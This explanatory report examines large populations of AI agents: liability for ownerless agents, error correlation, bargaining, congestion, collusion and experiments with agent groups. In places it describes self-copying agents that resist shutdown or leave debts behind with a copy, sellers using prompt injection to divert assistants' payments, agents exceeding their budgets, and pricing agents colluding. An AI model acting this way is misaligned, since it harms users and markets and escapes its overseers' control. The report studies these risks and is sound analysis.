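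### The law on ownerless agents

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, so it offers little help with an agent that acts for nobody. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list some of its main concerns: what an agent must disclose, how far its authority extends, its duty of loyalty and when it may delegate work. All of these depend on there being a principal.

Courts generally treat software as a thing, so someone harmed by an agent can't sue it and has to find a responsible person or company. Finding one may be fairly easy if the agent was abandoned, because the company that set it up probably remains liable, and forgetting about it looks more like negligence than an excuse. If someone deliberately released a self-funding agent, that person is the obvious defendant but may be anonymous. With a self-copying agent, the victim might try to sue whoever started the original or failed to secure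 it, but the owner of an infected TV box is usually another victim.

American courts have dealt with software that had no owner. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, relied partly on programs that nobody could change or remove. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction those programs, because the sanctions law covered property and nobody could own the programs. Prosecutors also charged people who built the service, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

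An AI agent should be easier to stop than those programs, since a court can order the owner of the computers it runs on to disconnect them. Such an order is much less useful if copies of the agent are spread over several countries, and Palisade's researchers said shutting down such an agent would be a jurisdictional nightmare.

An agent can control money without legally owning it. Any person or program with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. But if somebody empties the wallet, the agent can't go to court to recover the money. A court would probably look for the person who set up the agent or any victims it took the money from, and if it found neither, the state might take the money as unclaimed property.

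An agent could come closer to ownership by controlling a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows people to set up a limited liability company, put software in charge of its decisions through the operating agreement, and then withdraw. The company would own the property and sign the contracts. It is doubtful that this would work for long, because many states' laws dissolve such a company if it has no members for 90 days, and a court might reject an arrangement designed to avoid that rule.

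Some scholars want to give AI systems legal rights directly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, argued that capable AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They used game theory to argue that an AI system gains little from cooperating with people who can switch it off or rob it at any time, whereas one that can keep what it earns has something to lose from a conflict. If AI systems owned property, people they harmed could also claim compensation from it.

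In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to look into a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would then be responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not adopt the idea. A common worry was that manufacturers could shift their liability to machines. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

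That worry is weaker for agents that really have no owner, since there is nobody to shield, but people might then have a reason to make their agents ownerless. An agent that owed money could also start a copy of itself, transfer its assets to the copy and leave the debt with the original. To prevent this, a court would have to decide which copies count as the same debtor, which is what Arbel and colleagues mean by thick identity.

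Legal status could also help ownerless agents multiply. In AISI's early tests, identity checks were one of the few tasks at which every model failed. An agent that could lawfully open a bank account and rent a server in its own name would earn more easily (a higher *e* in the growth formula) and pay less for new copies (a lower *k*), and people would need a legal reason to shut it down (a lower *s*). Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest for systems that have reasons to keep their agreements, and a worm that copies itself as fast as it can may have no such reasons.

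Victims can be compensated without making the agent a legal person. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution also suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund to pay for damage that no insurance covered. A similar fund for AI agents, with contributions from the companies that develop and run them, could pay victims even when nobody can find an owner.

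## What theory says about very large numbers of interacting agents

Agents can cause problems for one another whether or not anyone owns them, so theorists who study large populations of agents tend to ask which agents interact with each other, how similar they are and what goals they have. Some of the theory is simple arithmetic, and much of the rest is economics that predates AI agents.

### Links between agents

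Among n agents there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, since each agent could deal with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. For 8 billion assistants, this makes about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs, far too many for anyone to test for bad combinations.

Hardly any of those pairs would ever interact, though. If each of n agents deals with k others, there are nk ÷ 2 links. With 100 contacts each, 8 billion assistants would have 400 billion links, or one for every 80 million possible pairs. If k stays the same, doubling the number of agents doubles the links but quadruples the possible pairs.

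The pattern of links between agents matters more than the number of links. If 999,999 links join a million agents in a chain, a false report that starts at one end has to pass through every agent to reach the other. If the same number of links connect one central agent to all the others, the report can reach everybody in two steps. Millions of assistants that book flights through one airline's agent come close to the second pattern. A fault in the central agent would affect all of them, but that agent is also the easiest to watch and repair.

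More contacts per agent can also turn a small problem into a very large one. Suppose an agent with an error has a 10% chance of passing it to each of its contacts. If every agent has 10 contacts, one that caught the error from a contact passes it to an average of 0.9 others. The error then dies out after reaching about 11 agents on average, whether the population is a million or a billion. If every agent has 20 contacts, the average is 1.9. An error that doesn't die out early then reaches about 80% of a large, randomly connected population. Real agents would probably form clusters, which usually slow the spread, so 80% may be too high.

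*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such network effects among seven main risk factors. They warn that small changes in the agents or their connections can dramatically change how the whole group behaves.

### Why errors may not average out

Averaging usually makes estimates more reliable. Suppose n assistants each estimate the fair price of a used car. Their errors have a variance of σ², meaning the average squared error, and are as likely to be too high as too low. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, then:

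variance of the average estimate = σ² ÷ n + (1 − 1/n) × ρσ²

As n grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ². If each estimate is typically wrong by $1,000, the average of a million independent estimates would be wrong by about $1. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the average would be wrong by about $316, and adding another billion agents would hardly improve it.

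An average over n correlated agents is as good as an average over n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. This equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Number of agents | Equivalent number if ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

AI agents are likely to share errors because many of them run on the same few models. Suppose five models have equal numbers of agents. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 between agents on the same model and none between agents on different models, the average correlation is 0.1, and a million agents are worth about ten independent ones. If one model runs half the agents and five others run a tenth each, the million are worth fewer than seven. The number could be even lower because developers train their models on much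 of the same text, which may lead different models to make the same errors.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They expect companies to copy the same agent within and between firms, which could produce mistakes "that do not wash out in the aggregate". They suggest that the 2010 stock market flash crash, which automated trading probably made worse, was an early example.

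They also describe when assistants' mistakes would do little damage to market prices. If an assistant misunderstands what its user likes, the user gets the wrong goods, but prices will still reflect what people want as long as each buyer is too small to affect prices and the assistants' mistakes are independent and average zero. If millions of assistants all favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them all, prices may start to reflect the assistants' bias instead.

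A shared bias isn't always harmful. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which the gap between what people want and what their agents choose pushes prices down, and consumers gain more from this than they lose from the mistakes. People also share errors, for example when they follow the same fashion or believe the same advertisement. The correlation among agents should therefore be compared with that among the people they replace, but nobody has good figures for the whole economy.

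Correlation matters most when many failures at once would do much more harm than the same failures spread over time. If each of a million agents fails on one day in a thousand and the failures are independent, about 1,000 fail every day, and a company can hire people to deal with that. If all the agents share the same fault, the average number of failures per day is the same, but nothing goes wrong for years and then a million fail on the same morning. However, one update might repair them all.

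### Rare faults

If agents have 100 billion interactions a day, a fault that occurs once in a billion interactions will occur about 100 times a day. Eight billion assistants would reach 100 billion interactions with about a dozen each. The billion agents that IDC forecasts for 2029 would take more than 200 billion actions a day.

Developers will have trouble finding such faults before release. In 10 million test runs, they would have a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion fault. To be 95% confident that a fault is at least that rare, they would need about 3 billion runs without seeing it.

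A hundred errors a day would hardly matter in a world of 8 billion people if each were an isolated mistake, such as a wrong restaurant booking, but errors that can spread are more worrying. In the earlier example with 10 contacts per agent, a hundred such errors would affect about 1,100 agents a day. With 20 contacts per agent, most of these errors would set off an outbreak, and a single outbreak would be enough to reach most of the population. Having more agents therefore makes a dangerous error more likely to start on any given day, while the pattern of contacts largely determines how far it spreads.

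This calculation assumes that faults occur at random, but many software faults occur every time the program receives a certain unusual input. Such a fault is rare only because the input is rare, so an attacker who discovers the input can trigger the fault as often as they like.

### Cheaper bargaining

Large numbers of agents could also do a lot of good. The argument for this starts with the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that using a market has costs, because buyers and sellers have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that others keep to them. In 1960 he argued that if bargaining cost nothing and everybody's rights were clear, people could efficiently settle conflicts over problems such as noise and smoke among themselves.

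Suppose a bar wants to hold a late concert that would earn it $600. Two hundred neighbours would each pay $5 for a quiet night, or $1,000 in total. If the bar has the right to hold the concert, the neighbours could pay it $800 to cancel, and everybody would be better off. If the neighbours have the right to quiet, the bar would need to offer them $1,000, which is more than the concert earns, so the night is quiet in either case.

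In practice, nobody bargains. If each of the 200 neighbours spent an hour worth $20 on it, bargaining would cost $4,000 for a gain of $400. If their assistants could do it for ten cents each, it would cost $20.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to reduce such costs dramatically. People negotiate impatiently because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start very early. In their example, an agent starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* presents this kind of bargaining as part of a positive vision of life with very capable AI. He led a policy team at Google DeepMind when he wrote it, but wrote in a personal capacity.

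Agents could also make it possible to match people in better ways. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure for matching two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. Participants have to rank their options, and nobody has time to rank thousands of employers. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could work out the ranking from a description of what its user wants.

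Whether more agents help people depends on how well the agents understand their users. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which "AI clones" look for partners on people's behalf. Each clone can search an infinite population of other clones, but it represents its user slightly inaccurately. When enough different qualities matter in a partner, people do better by meeting two others in person than by relying on the clones' search.

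Easier bargaining also gives people no reason to be honest. Each neighbour's assistant could claim that its user doesn't mind the music, to try to get the other 199 to pay. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if only you know how much you value a shared benefit, and you can refuse to take part, the chance that the group agrees to pay for it falls towards zero as the group grows, even when the benefit is worth the cost. Easier negotiation doesn't solve this, so agents seem more likely to settle disputes among a few parties than disputes among millions.

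Hadfield and Koh describe another danger, a "race to the bottom", that can arise with only two agents. Negotiators often do better if they seem less desperate for a deal, and users can make their agents as stubborn as they like. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $10,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $12,000. If each tells their agent to insist on at least $1,500 of that $2,000 difference, the agents can't reach a deal.

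### Congestion

A request that takes almost no effort to send may still take time to answer. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one vacancy each. If everybody sends 5 applications, each employer has to read 50 on average. If agents apply for every job on everybody's behalf, each employer has to read 1,000, and still only 100 people get jobs. It makes sense for each person to apply for every job, because someone who applies for only 5 may lose all of them to people who applied for 100.

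The applications also become less informative. A carefully written letter used to suggest that the applicant really wanted that particular job. At the price OpenAI charged for GPT-5 in 2025, a letter of about 750 words cost one cent, and a model of the same quality would now write it for much less.

Public offices and courts would have the same problem, and they can rarely hire staff as fast as agents can file claims. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, and:

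average days to finish a request = 1 ÷ (requests the office can handle per day − requests it receives per day)

An office that can handle 100 requests a day and receives 90 finishes each one, on average, a tenth of a day after it arrives. If it receives 10% more, or 99, the average rises tenfold to a full day. If it receives 110, the backlog grows by 10 every day until fewer requests arrive or the office expands. Gartner's forecast that agents will clog public services is therefore plausible even if agents add only modestly to the number of claims.

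Some of the extra claims would be welcome. Some people never claim benefits they are entitled to because the forms are too hard, and few people go to court over a $40 refund. The office would need more staff and money even if agents filed only valid claims. If they filed anything that might succeed, it would also need a cheap way to reject the bad claims. Agents could help read the claims, though a court might be unwilling to let one decide a case.

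Shops can more easily charge for requests. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites might charge for each post. They also point to the internet company Cloudflare's "pay-per-crawl" service, which lets website owners charge agents for visiting. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the costs they impose on others.

Even a tiny fee can deter low-value messages. A message with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $100 is worth one cent to the sender, so a five-cent fee makes it not worth sending. Somebody who seriously wants the job or the hotel room would hardly notice the fee. But fees are less suitable for courts and benefit offices, where they can discourage the poorest claimants. A limit on claims per person would avoid this problem, but the office would need to know which person is behind each agent.

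In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh ask whether congestion could cancel out all the gains from easier search, but do not answer the question. The answer probably differs by market. An employer with one vacancy gains little from the thousandth application, while an online shop can serve the thousandth customer almost as easily as the first.

### Auctions with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions to decide who gets scarce resources when millions of agents compete for them. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people, each given the same number of clamshells, bidding for an island's resources. In their version, each user gets the same amount of a virtual currency. Users' agents spend it bidding for shared resources such as computing power, data or a place near the front of a queue, and bid more for whatever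 their users want most.

Dworkin considered the result fair if nobody preferred someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each and both want the same priority slot, which is worth 60 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben. Ana's agent wins it for 41 credits. The slot and her remaining 59 credits are worth 119 to her, so she wouldn't swap with Ben. Ben still has 100 credits, so he can outbid her next time, and he wouldn't swap either because the slot and 59 credits are worth only 99 to him.

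The auction could also reduce congestion, because each successful request uses up credits. Since each user has the same budget, someone running a thousand agents has no more to spend than someone running one.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal chances, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. They also acknowledge that the agents need to understand their users well, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part. The proposal gives each person one budget, so it works much better for assistants than for independent agents. If an agent acts for a company or for nobody, someone would first have to decide whose budget it shares.

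The same researchers expect agents to negotiate far more often than people can, and call this high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading in financial markets. If faster negotiators get better deals, everybody has a reason to speed up. The researchers think the extra computing could help people reach agreements that suit them better, but small advantages could also compound. An agent that increases its user's budget by 0.1% with each deal would multiply it by 2.7 after a thousand deals. An agent might complete that many in an afternoon, rather than the years a person might need.

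Speed also leaves people less time to intervene. Suppose two agents keep reacting to each other's price changes, and each change is 1% larger than the last. After ten changes, the size of each change has grown by about 10%. If the agents make ten changes a second and somebody notices after a minute, the changes have grown to nearly 400 times their original size. This can happen with only two agents, though such loops have more chances to start in a large population.

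### When competition helps

Tomašev and colleagues support the case for decentralised markets with a surprising result about traffic. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) studies self-driving cars that travel between two places every day by one of two roads. The top road always takes one hour. The time on the bottom road, in hours, equals the fraction of cars that use it, so the trip takes half an hour if half the cars take that road.

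If a fraction x of the cars use the bottom road, the average journey takes (1 − x) + x² hours. This is lowest, at 45 minutes, when half the cars use each road. But anyone on the top road would save time by switching, so if everybody chooses selfishly, they all end up on the bottom road and take an hour.

Now suppose that companies choose the routes but passengers can override them. Each company sends half of its own cars along each road and rotates which cars take the slow one, so that everybody averages 45 minutes. To discourage cheating, the companies respond to it by routing selfishly for several days, which makes the bottom road more crowded. With equally large companies, the fraction of cars on that road during the punishment is:

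number of companies ÷ (number of companies + 1)

A passenger who always takes the bottom road would spend that fraction of an hour on it, so the threat works only if the fraction is high enough that the journey takes at least the usual 45 minutes.

| Equal companies | Time on the bottom road during punishment | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | No |
| 2 | 40 minutes | No |
| 3 | 45 minutes | Just |
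| 4 | 48 minutes | Yes |
| 10 | 55 minutes | Yes |

A single company can't make a believable threat to route its cars selfishly, because that would hurt all its own customers. With several companies, each one's best response to the others' selfish routing is to be selfish too, so none gains by abandoning the punishment. Four equal companies would need to keep up the punishment for 12 days. Geffner and colleagues proved that the arrangement can work whenever every company controls less than a quarter of the cars. It can't work if there are only two companies or if one controls more than half the cars.

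The result depends heavily on passengers being able to override the route. If cars had to follow their assigned routes, one company could send half of them each way. Geffner and colleagues also assume that everyone cares enough about future journeys. They have proved the result only for this two-road network, though they conjecture that something similar holds for others.

The number of cars makes no difference in this model, which treats traffic as a continuous flow, but having several companies does help. A billion agents run by two companies would be like the second row of the table, so the result supports competition between the companies that control agents more than large numbers of agents.

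### Which risks grow with numbers

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether we want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when we want them to compete. Making each agent loyal to its user doesn't prevent conflict, since the users may want different things.

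Coordination fails more often when more agents have to act together. If each agent follows a shared convention 99% of the time, independently of the others, ten agents all follow it about 90% of the time, a hundred about 37%, and a thousand almost never. But if agents only need to coordinate in pairs, the size of the population doesn't matter. Copies of the same model may also coordinate more easily, because they tend to interpret vague instructions the same way.

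Some conflicts, such as a threat or a bargain that breaks down, need only two agents. Conflicts over shared resources get worse as the number of agents grows. Suppose an extra request to a shared server earns its sender $10 but slows the server down at a cost of $30, divided equally among all its users. With two users, the sender bears $15 of the cost, which is more than it earns, so it has a reason to hold back. With four, it bears only $7.50 and sends the request. With a million, its share of the cost is too small to affect its decision.

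AI agents may be able to avoid some conflicts that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz on agents that can read each other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. An agent programmed to cooperate only with programs identical to itself can safely cooperate with a copy, even if they meet only once. This would be harder for agents built on language models, because two copies of the same model with different instructions may behave quite differently.

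Collusion usually gets harder as the number of sellers grows. In the textbook model, n sellers agree on a high price, and a seller that undercuts the others takes the whole market for a day before the agreement collapses. The agreement holds only if each seller values tomorrow's profit at least 1 − 1/n times as much as today's. This threshold is 50% for two sellers and 99% for a hundred. If agents can respond to a price cut within a minute, much larger groups can keep prices high, because the cheater gains only a minute's extra profit.

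Having many sellers is even less protection against high prices if they all use the same agent. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company could attract customers among sellers by supplying agents that are good at keeping prices high, which would allow indirect collusion. A thousand shops might then compete no harder than two, without any agreement among them. In some experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without being designed to.

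Security gets harder as the number of agents grows, because an attacker may need only one weak agent to get in. If each agent in a company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a password, the chance that at least one does is 1% with 100 agents and 63% with 10,000. The company can reduce the risk by keeping valuable passwords from most of its agents.

Competition can also change what kinds of agents exist, which Hammond and colleagues call selection pressure. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter gives an extreme case from a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. If buyers can't reliably recognise the machines that copy themselves too much, those machines take over, and eventually the whole economy produces AI and nothing for people. This result depends on buyers continuing to pay for machines that give them nothing,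 so it is more useful as an argument for being able to tell agents apart than as a forecast.

A group of agents might be able to do things that none of its members can. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), Krier, Tomašev and three colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in groups of less capable agents with complementary skills. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. They call their hypothesis "patchwork AGI" and contrast it with most safety research, which assumes that AGI will appear in a single system. A million copies of one agent can do more work than a single copy but bring few new skills, so a small group of very different agents might reach AGI before a much larger group of identical ones.

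## Controlled experiments with groups of agents

Researchers can test parts of this theory by giving a group of agents the same task dozens of times and changing one thing at a time. Most of the groups have had between two and a few hundred agents, and many used models from 2024 and 2025. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how agents affect each other than of how billions of them would behave.

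### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, players have to settle on a shared name without being told which one to use. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents. Each group consisted of copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters as a name. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent saw only its own last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a group.

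Two agents that choose at random from ten letters match only a tenth of the time. But agents nearly always keep a letter that has just worked and drop one that has just failed, so a letter that gets slightly ahead tends to spread. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer.

Ashery and colleagues compared their agents with a simple mathematical model of the game, and the agents' success rose in much the same way as the model's. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares more language models with a standard version of that mathematical model. Every language model that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times as fast as the mathematical model.

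The winning letter was often predictable. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is consistent with having no preference, but all 40 groups ended up on M. The bias came from how agents reacted to their past games. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose M 55% of the time. With the letters in that history swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 55% of the time, but the agent chose M 85% of the time. Testing agents one at a time, before they had played any games, would not have revealed this bias.

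Ashery and colleagues report such a collective bias in all four models, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Groups of Claude agents chose one letter 26 times and the other 14 times, and 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

Chance matters less in larger groups, according to *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), which studies the naming game with GPT-4o and other models. This is probably because random choices average out as a group grows. If agents choose between two letters at random, the share that picks one of them will typically differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only 0.0016 points in a group of a billion. Chance would hide a built-in preference of 51% to 49% in the small group, but that preference would almost certainly decide the outcome in the large one.

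It is less clear whether very large groups would agree at all. Ashery and colleagues found that groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many rounds to agree as smaller groups. But *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) found that agents become less likely to follow the majority as their group grows, until agreement is practically impossible. The size at which this happens rises exponentially with a model's language ability. For the best models tested, it was larger than a typical informal human group, which the paper puts at 150 to 300 people. The two results may differ because Ashery and colleagues rewarded agents for matching, while De Marzo and colleagues gave them no incentive to agree.

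### Overturning an agreed name

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could change a name that everyone else had adopted. They added agents that always used the other name and looked for the smallest number that made the rest switch. The "stronger" name in the table is the one that groups usually chose when they started without an agreed name.

| Model | Group size | Stubborn agents needed against the weaker name | Against the stronger name |
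|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without outside pressure. The result for Llama 3, where one agent converted a group of 48, is the most alarming but also the least certain, because it comes from three runs rather than ten and each agent remembered only three games instead of five.

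Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. AI agents don't seem to have a common threshold, even among later models. In the 2026 benchmark, which also used groups of 24, two models changed names when 20% of the agents were stubborn, and five needed 30% or more. Two others didn't change at any share tested, and two never agreed on a name.

In most of these groups, every agent ran on the same model, but agents from different companies will also have to deal with one another. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) describes naming games played by mixed groups of models from seven families, in which the name favoured by the stronger model took over. Its explanation is that all the models tend to repeat what most of their recent partners said, but larger models do so more firmly. If this also happens outside the laboratory, the company with the strongest model could unintentionally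 set conventions for everyone else's agents.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents shifted a human group's shared conventions through many small adjustments, although nobody had made them mediators. An outside observer could mistake the result for an agreement that people had reached by themselves.

### Assistants that shop

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 assistants buy for customers and 300 agents sell for businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The assistant searches for businesses, asks their agents about prices and features, and accepts an offer.

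An order that meets all the customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. If a meal costs $20 on average, an assistant that finds the right one for $18 gains its customer $22. If the customer requires live music and the assistant pays $18 for a meal at a restaurant without it, the customer loses $18.

The researchers compared the assistants with fixed rules, such as always choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Assistants running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beat that rule even when they used an ordinary search engine. When the researchers gave the assistants the three best matches for each request, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for all customers.

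When each assistant saw 100 search results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The warning in the paper's abstract that performance "degrades sharply with scale" refers to this number of search results, not to the number of agents. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. A market with more sellers would give assistants longer lists, but a good search engine could shorten them.

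Assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, taking it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell, which fits the earlier worry about a race for speed in negotiations. But the three businesses were identical in a similar test of whether assistants favour the top search result. If the offers here were identical too, taking the first one did the customer no harm, and we can't infer from the result how often an assistant would turn down a better offer that came later.

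Some sellers in the experiment claimed awards they hadn't won, invented reviews, or used prompt injection, which meant putting text in their descriptions that looked like an instruction to choose them. Practically none of this worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the seller who used it. A trick that works on a popular model would work on all of its users' assistants, so a dishonest seller could earn far more from it in a large market.

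### When one side has the weaker agent

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make bargaining much cheaper, but some people will have better negotiators than others. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured what the weaker side loses. They had nine models haggle in pairs over real cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. To isolate the effect of ability, the researchers compared seven pairs of models on the 39 deals that all seven pairs had completed.

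When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. The table applies the discounts from this pairing and two unequal ones to a car with a list price of $10,000.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Price of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $9,389 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $9,701 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $8,265 |

The weaker buyer pays about $300 more, but the weaker seller receives over $1,100 less. If the car cost the seller $8,000, its profit falls by about four-fifths, from $1,389 to $265. Zhu and colleagues report smaller effects, with weak buyers paying 1% to 2% more and weak sellers receiving 7% to 14% less. These percentages are based on average payments of around $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate them. They also measure changes in price, and a seller with fixed costs loses a larger share of its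 profit than of its price.

Zhu and colleagues worry mainly about shoppers whose small models negotiate with a big merchant's powerful one. Their results suggest that a small shop with a cheap agent could lose more than such a shopper. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

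Some agents also broke their instructions. As a buyer, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 are both old now, so the size of these losses may be out of date, but the advantage will persist as long as some people can afford much better agents than others.

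### When adding agents helps

A company can also put several agents on the same job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers together. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and some debate.

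The researchers gave teams and single agents about the same total computing budget. This makes the comparison fair, but it tests how best to divide a fixed budget, not whether a company could get better results by paying for more agents. The figures below are average success rates across the models.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
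| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study a company's filings, news and operations separately and then combine what they find. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents. Only the crafting agent had anything useful to do, and the team used up its budget on messages.

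Adding agents lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all tasks and types of team. Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That fits the results for software and Minecraft but not for office work, where a single agent scored 63% and the best team did slightly better. If the rule is roughly right, teams should help less as models improve on tasks that are hard for today's agents.

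The paper reports that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures cause. But the share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for single agents. Independent teams did worst overall, probably because nobody checked their answers.

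Kim and colleagues used teams of at most four agents in their main experiments, but also tried teams of up to nine with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and a decentralised team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives a similar number for building web applications, where each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination used more tokens than it saved. But this study measured token use, and a larger team might still have produced a better application.

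Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of rounds of reasoning that a team of n agents needs for a task:

rounds = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, doubling a large team makes the work take a little over three times as long. Ten agents would need about 157 rounds, compared with 7 for a single agent in the experiments, and a thousand would need about 400,000. The last figure isn't a literal prediction, since the formula comes from very small teams, but it shows why a thousand agents can't usefully work as a single team. A company that runs thousands of agents would do better to give most of them separate jobs.

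### Sharing a limited resource

Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month up to that limit. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15 tonnes in one month, the remaining 25 tonnes grow only to 50, and the agents could empty the lake the next month.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested language models on three problems of this kind in a simulation called GovSim. With the best of 15 models, the shared resource survived in fewer than 54% of cases, and most models failed to sustain it. The agents needed to talk to one another to succeed. The researchers also tried telling the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, because an agent might overfish only because it failed to think ahead.

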